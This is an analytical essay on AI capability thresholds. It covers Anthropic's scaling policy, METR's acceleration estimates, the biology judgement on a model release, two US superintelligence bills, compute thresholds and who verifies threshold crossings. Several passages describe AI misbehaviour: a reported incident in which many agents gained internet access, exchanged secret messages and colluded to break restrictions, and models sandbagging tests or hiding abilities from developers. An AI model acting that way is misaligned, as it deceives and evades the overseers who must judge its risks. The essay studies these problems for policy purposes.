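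In its November assessment of the company, METR estimated that the pace of improvement had about doubled, mostly because of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate favours the same kinds of work as the discovery criterion.

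Even if METR's central figures are exactly right, whether the threshold is met depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy. The policy compares the current rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. On METR's figures, the current rate is twice that earlier rate but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI.

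On a strict reading, progress has to double by both comparisons, so it falls short. But the policy also requires that automation plausibly expl
 a substantial part of the doubling. That condition would add almost nothing if the second comparison already removed every other cause, which is a reason to doubt the strict reading.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, uses only the first comparison in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. She also reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days later, Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) to Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold crossed.

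### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that it had not reached CB-2. Earlier judgements had also been close. In June Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than its decisions on previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held the same view "with some uncertainty".

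Mowshowitz quotes the evidence for the November decision. Participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two projects, the first on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria, not people) and the second on rare-earth elements. In the bacteriophage group, 13 of 16 participants believed they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth group. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would have taken 15 working days. If participants used the full 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them about 7.5 times faster.

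But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered. A leading specialist would supply that judgement, so the results support the decision that Mythos can't yet replace one.

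The trial had only 16 participants, so a result of 13 is compatible with a true share from about 54% to 96%. The participants were also guessing what they could have done without the model, whereas a comparison group would have shown this directly. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, highlights how much Anthropic depends on tests with human participants. MCNAIR knows of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

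Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but asks what result would have reversed it. Anthropic had named the ability and run a test, but had not fixed a score that would count as crossing the threshold. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. That reason is sensible, but without a fixed score, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has applied its standard consistently. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

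Anthropic restricted access before a model had reached CB-2. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos.

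### Two American bills, word by word

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, offers two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one. The sponsors had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, so this description comes from their summary.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
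|---|---|
| "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" | How much time, money and skill an easy change may take |
| "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" | Whether the human is an average adult or an expert |
| "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | How many domains, and whether failures elsewhere matter |
| "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | How anyone could test this safely |
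| "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | Whether undermining a government is enough by itself |

The sponsors have also described the ban in other ways. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban as covering systems that "surpass" human intelligence, a higher standard than matching it. The ban also covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, which could include a system of modest general ability. Sanders described superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. A court would apply the final text, but developers can't yet tell which of these standards it will contain.

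An earlier bill, S. 2938, has a narrower definition. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A system is superintelligent under this bill only if it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, all of these characteristics:

- **Autonomy.** It can pursue broad objectives effectively for long periods in open-ended environments.
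- **Breadth.** It can match or exceed human performance across "most domains or tasks".
- **Evasion of control.** It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

"Most" is stricter than "a broad range", since 30 domains out of 100 are arguably a broad range but not most. The third condition has two hedges, "potentially" and "plausibly", so it might cover a system that has never tried to escape control and might never succeed.

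| System | Ban Act, matching people | Ban Act, disempowering humanity | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No, it has one domain | No | No |
| Omnii-1, which designs viruses | No | No, it can't plan or carry out a takeover | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes, if the standard is an average adult | Nobody has shown that it could | Arguable |

If the standard is an average adult, the Ban Act could outlaw products that companies already sell. On the day Sanders announced the Act, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, thought might qualify as AGI. Anthropic could not avoid the ban by selling only Fable, because Fable is the same model as Mythos and the definition includes systems that someone could easily modify.

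Evasion of control is the condition in S. 2938 that is in doubt. Sanders's office cites a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained internet access, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. This shows that agents can evade control, but they did it by cooperating, and the bill requires the ability to modify their own functions. GPT-6 Astra has improved a small model by editing that model's internal numbers, but this was a separate model, not Astra itself.

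### Thresholds based on computing power

The main duties in S. 2938 apply to anyone who develops a system using more than 10^26 operations for training, whether or not the system meets the bill's definition of superintelligence. These developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The definition affects only the programme's research, which includes advising Congress on whether systems could reach superintelligence and what the government might do, possibly including nationalisation.

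Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the bill's threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26, just above it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

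Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, because better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable system with fewer operations. S. 2938 would impose no duties for a system trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it was.

Lowering the training-compute threshold would help only for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The threshold would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep covering models of the same ability, and it would cover more small developers as it fell. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve each change by joint resolution. Training thresholds also don't count the computing used after training, when thousands of copies of a model work on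 one problem.

Computing power can still serve as a first filter, since almost no model far below the frontier needs expensive testing. Lawmakers can also restrict computing power without measuring any model. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. This rule would be easy to enforce, but it would slow useful systems along with dangerous ones and would not affect better algorithms running in existing data centres.

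### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

Companies can also agree to let a third party decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft special access to OpenAI's technology, which was to last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. As Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports, the companies agreed on 28 October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. Microsoft also gained rights, through 2032, to models developed after AGI.

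OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft in delaying it, so neither was a good judge. A panel avoids this conflict of interest but still needs a standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to their value. A system that outperforms people at 60 out of 100 tasks, which together account for only 40% of all wages, would meet the definition by number but not by value. An autonomous system could also meet it by doing ordinary office work very well, without discovering anything.

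### Early warning and later confirmation

The discovery criterion can confirm an ability only after a system has used it and other people have checked the result. A threshold can give a warning before release if the test is good enough and developers run it in time. The record so far is mixed. Almost four months after the date it was assessing, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the research threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to this threshold are becoming harder to measure.

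Faster progress also gives developers less warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and one that might be dangerous. If progress is ninefold a year, as in the company's example, six months bring a threefold gain, which fits within the buffer. At double that rate, the six-month gain would be ninefold, so a company that tested every six months could pass from apparent safety to danger between tests. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

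Thresholds and the discovery criterion also measure different things. A model that gives novices reliable instructions for making a known nerve agent crosses CB-1 but fails the criterion, because it has discovered nothing. A regulator who relied on the criterion would wrongly allow the model.

The thresholds could also miss a superintelligent system. A system that made many non-obvious discoveries in materials, economics, archaeology and pure mathematics might well be superintelligent, but if it were no help with weapons and did not accelerate AI research, it would cross none of the research or weapons thresholds in the table above. A smaller gap already exists in Anthropic's policy, whose four thresholds concern known weapons, new weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. None is specifically about breaking encryption, though Anthropic tests its models'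 hacking ability. In December 2026 it announced that an unreleased model had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

### Secret discoveries and hidden abilities

Discoveries count under the criterion only if someone outside the company can verify them, so a company can delay a verdict on its system by publishing nothing. Companies have the strongest commercial reason to hide discoveries that improve their own AI, and those discoveries also matter most for the research threshold. METR's data covers published discoveries, so it could not have included any that companies kept secret.

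Confidential testing deals with this problem better, because an evaluator can inspect an unreleased model and publish only the conclusion, but the public then has to trust the evaluator. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the details could help other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason, but outside researchers cannot check whether METR weighed the evidence correctly.

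A model could also hide its ability from its own developers. If it can answer 80 of 100 dangerous questions and the trigger is 60, it could answer 55 and appear safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company may be underestimating its models' covert abilities and how often they recognise tests. S. 2938 classes a system hiding its true capabilities as "scheming behavior" and would have the Department of Energy gather data on it.

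Evaluators can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training a copy of the model on similar questions. This works best when they know the right answers, so it is less useful for abilities beyond the human level. A record of discoveries has an advantage here because a new, correct proof is evidence of ability even if the system deliberately does badly on tests. If a model does badly on a chemistry test and then makes a chemical discovery in its ordinary work, its developers have reason to distrust the test.

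### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' systems being just as risky, the board and the trust must approve it.

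Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report has major redactions and covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it, so if it wrongly decides that one has not, it also has no obligation to have an outsider check that decision. Other safeguards exist but are weaker than an automatic rule. The trust can request a review anyway, and METR reviewed the August report even though Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed the threshold.

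The company can also change the thresholds. Three of the four revisions between April and July 2026 reworded a threshold. The company gave a reason for each change, and never correcting a badly worded threshold would be worse. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then. He also expects companies to act on an obviously risky model that technically stays below the threshold, and Anthropic's early restrictions on biology questions fit that prediction.

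The main advantage of the discovery criterion in policies, laws and contracts is that some results can be checked without relying on any particular person's judgment. For example, software can check a proof written in Lean. Somebody still has to choose the domains and decide what counts as valuable and non-obvious. A developer that made those choices for its own system would have the same conflict of interest as one that applied its own thresholds. An independent panel could make them before the results were known.

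### Using both, or using neither term

Regulators could use capability thresholds to decide which precautions to require, and use discoveries to check whether the thresholds work. Suppose tests detect 70 of every 100 dangerous systems before release, and half of the other 30 are identified within a year because they make discoveries that their test scores did not predict. Fifteen systems would then remain undetected instead of 30, and the regulator would know which tests to repair. The benefit would be smaller if systems missed by the tests also tended to be missed by the later check, as a system that deliberately hid its abilities might be.

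Lawmakers might not need the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI". If Congress deleted the definition of superintelligence from S. 2938, developers would have the same duties and face the same fines, because those depend on computing power. A law could also name specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen or disabling a shutdown command, and regulate each separately. Under such a law, judges would not have to decide what intelligence is, and a narrow system that was dangerous in only one way would still be covered.

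A law that lists specific dangers can cover only those that lawmakers have thought of. A general term can cover abilities that nobody foresaw, so someone who wants to ban superintelligence permanently may accept a vague one. The Ban Act's second definition is a compromise, since it names an outcome, the disempowerment of humanity, without requiring any measure of intelligence. Regulators can't test for that outcome directly, so they would have to infer it from abilities they can test, such as a system's ability to break into networks, copy itself to other computers and deceive its operators, and would need a threshold for each.
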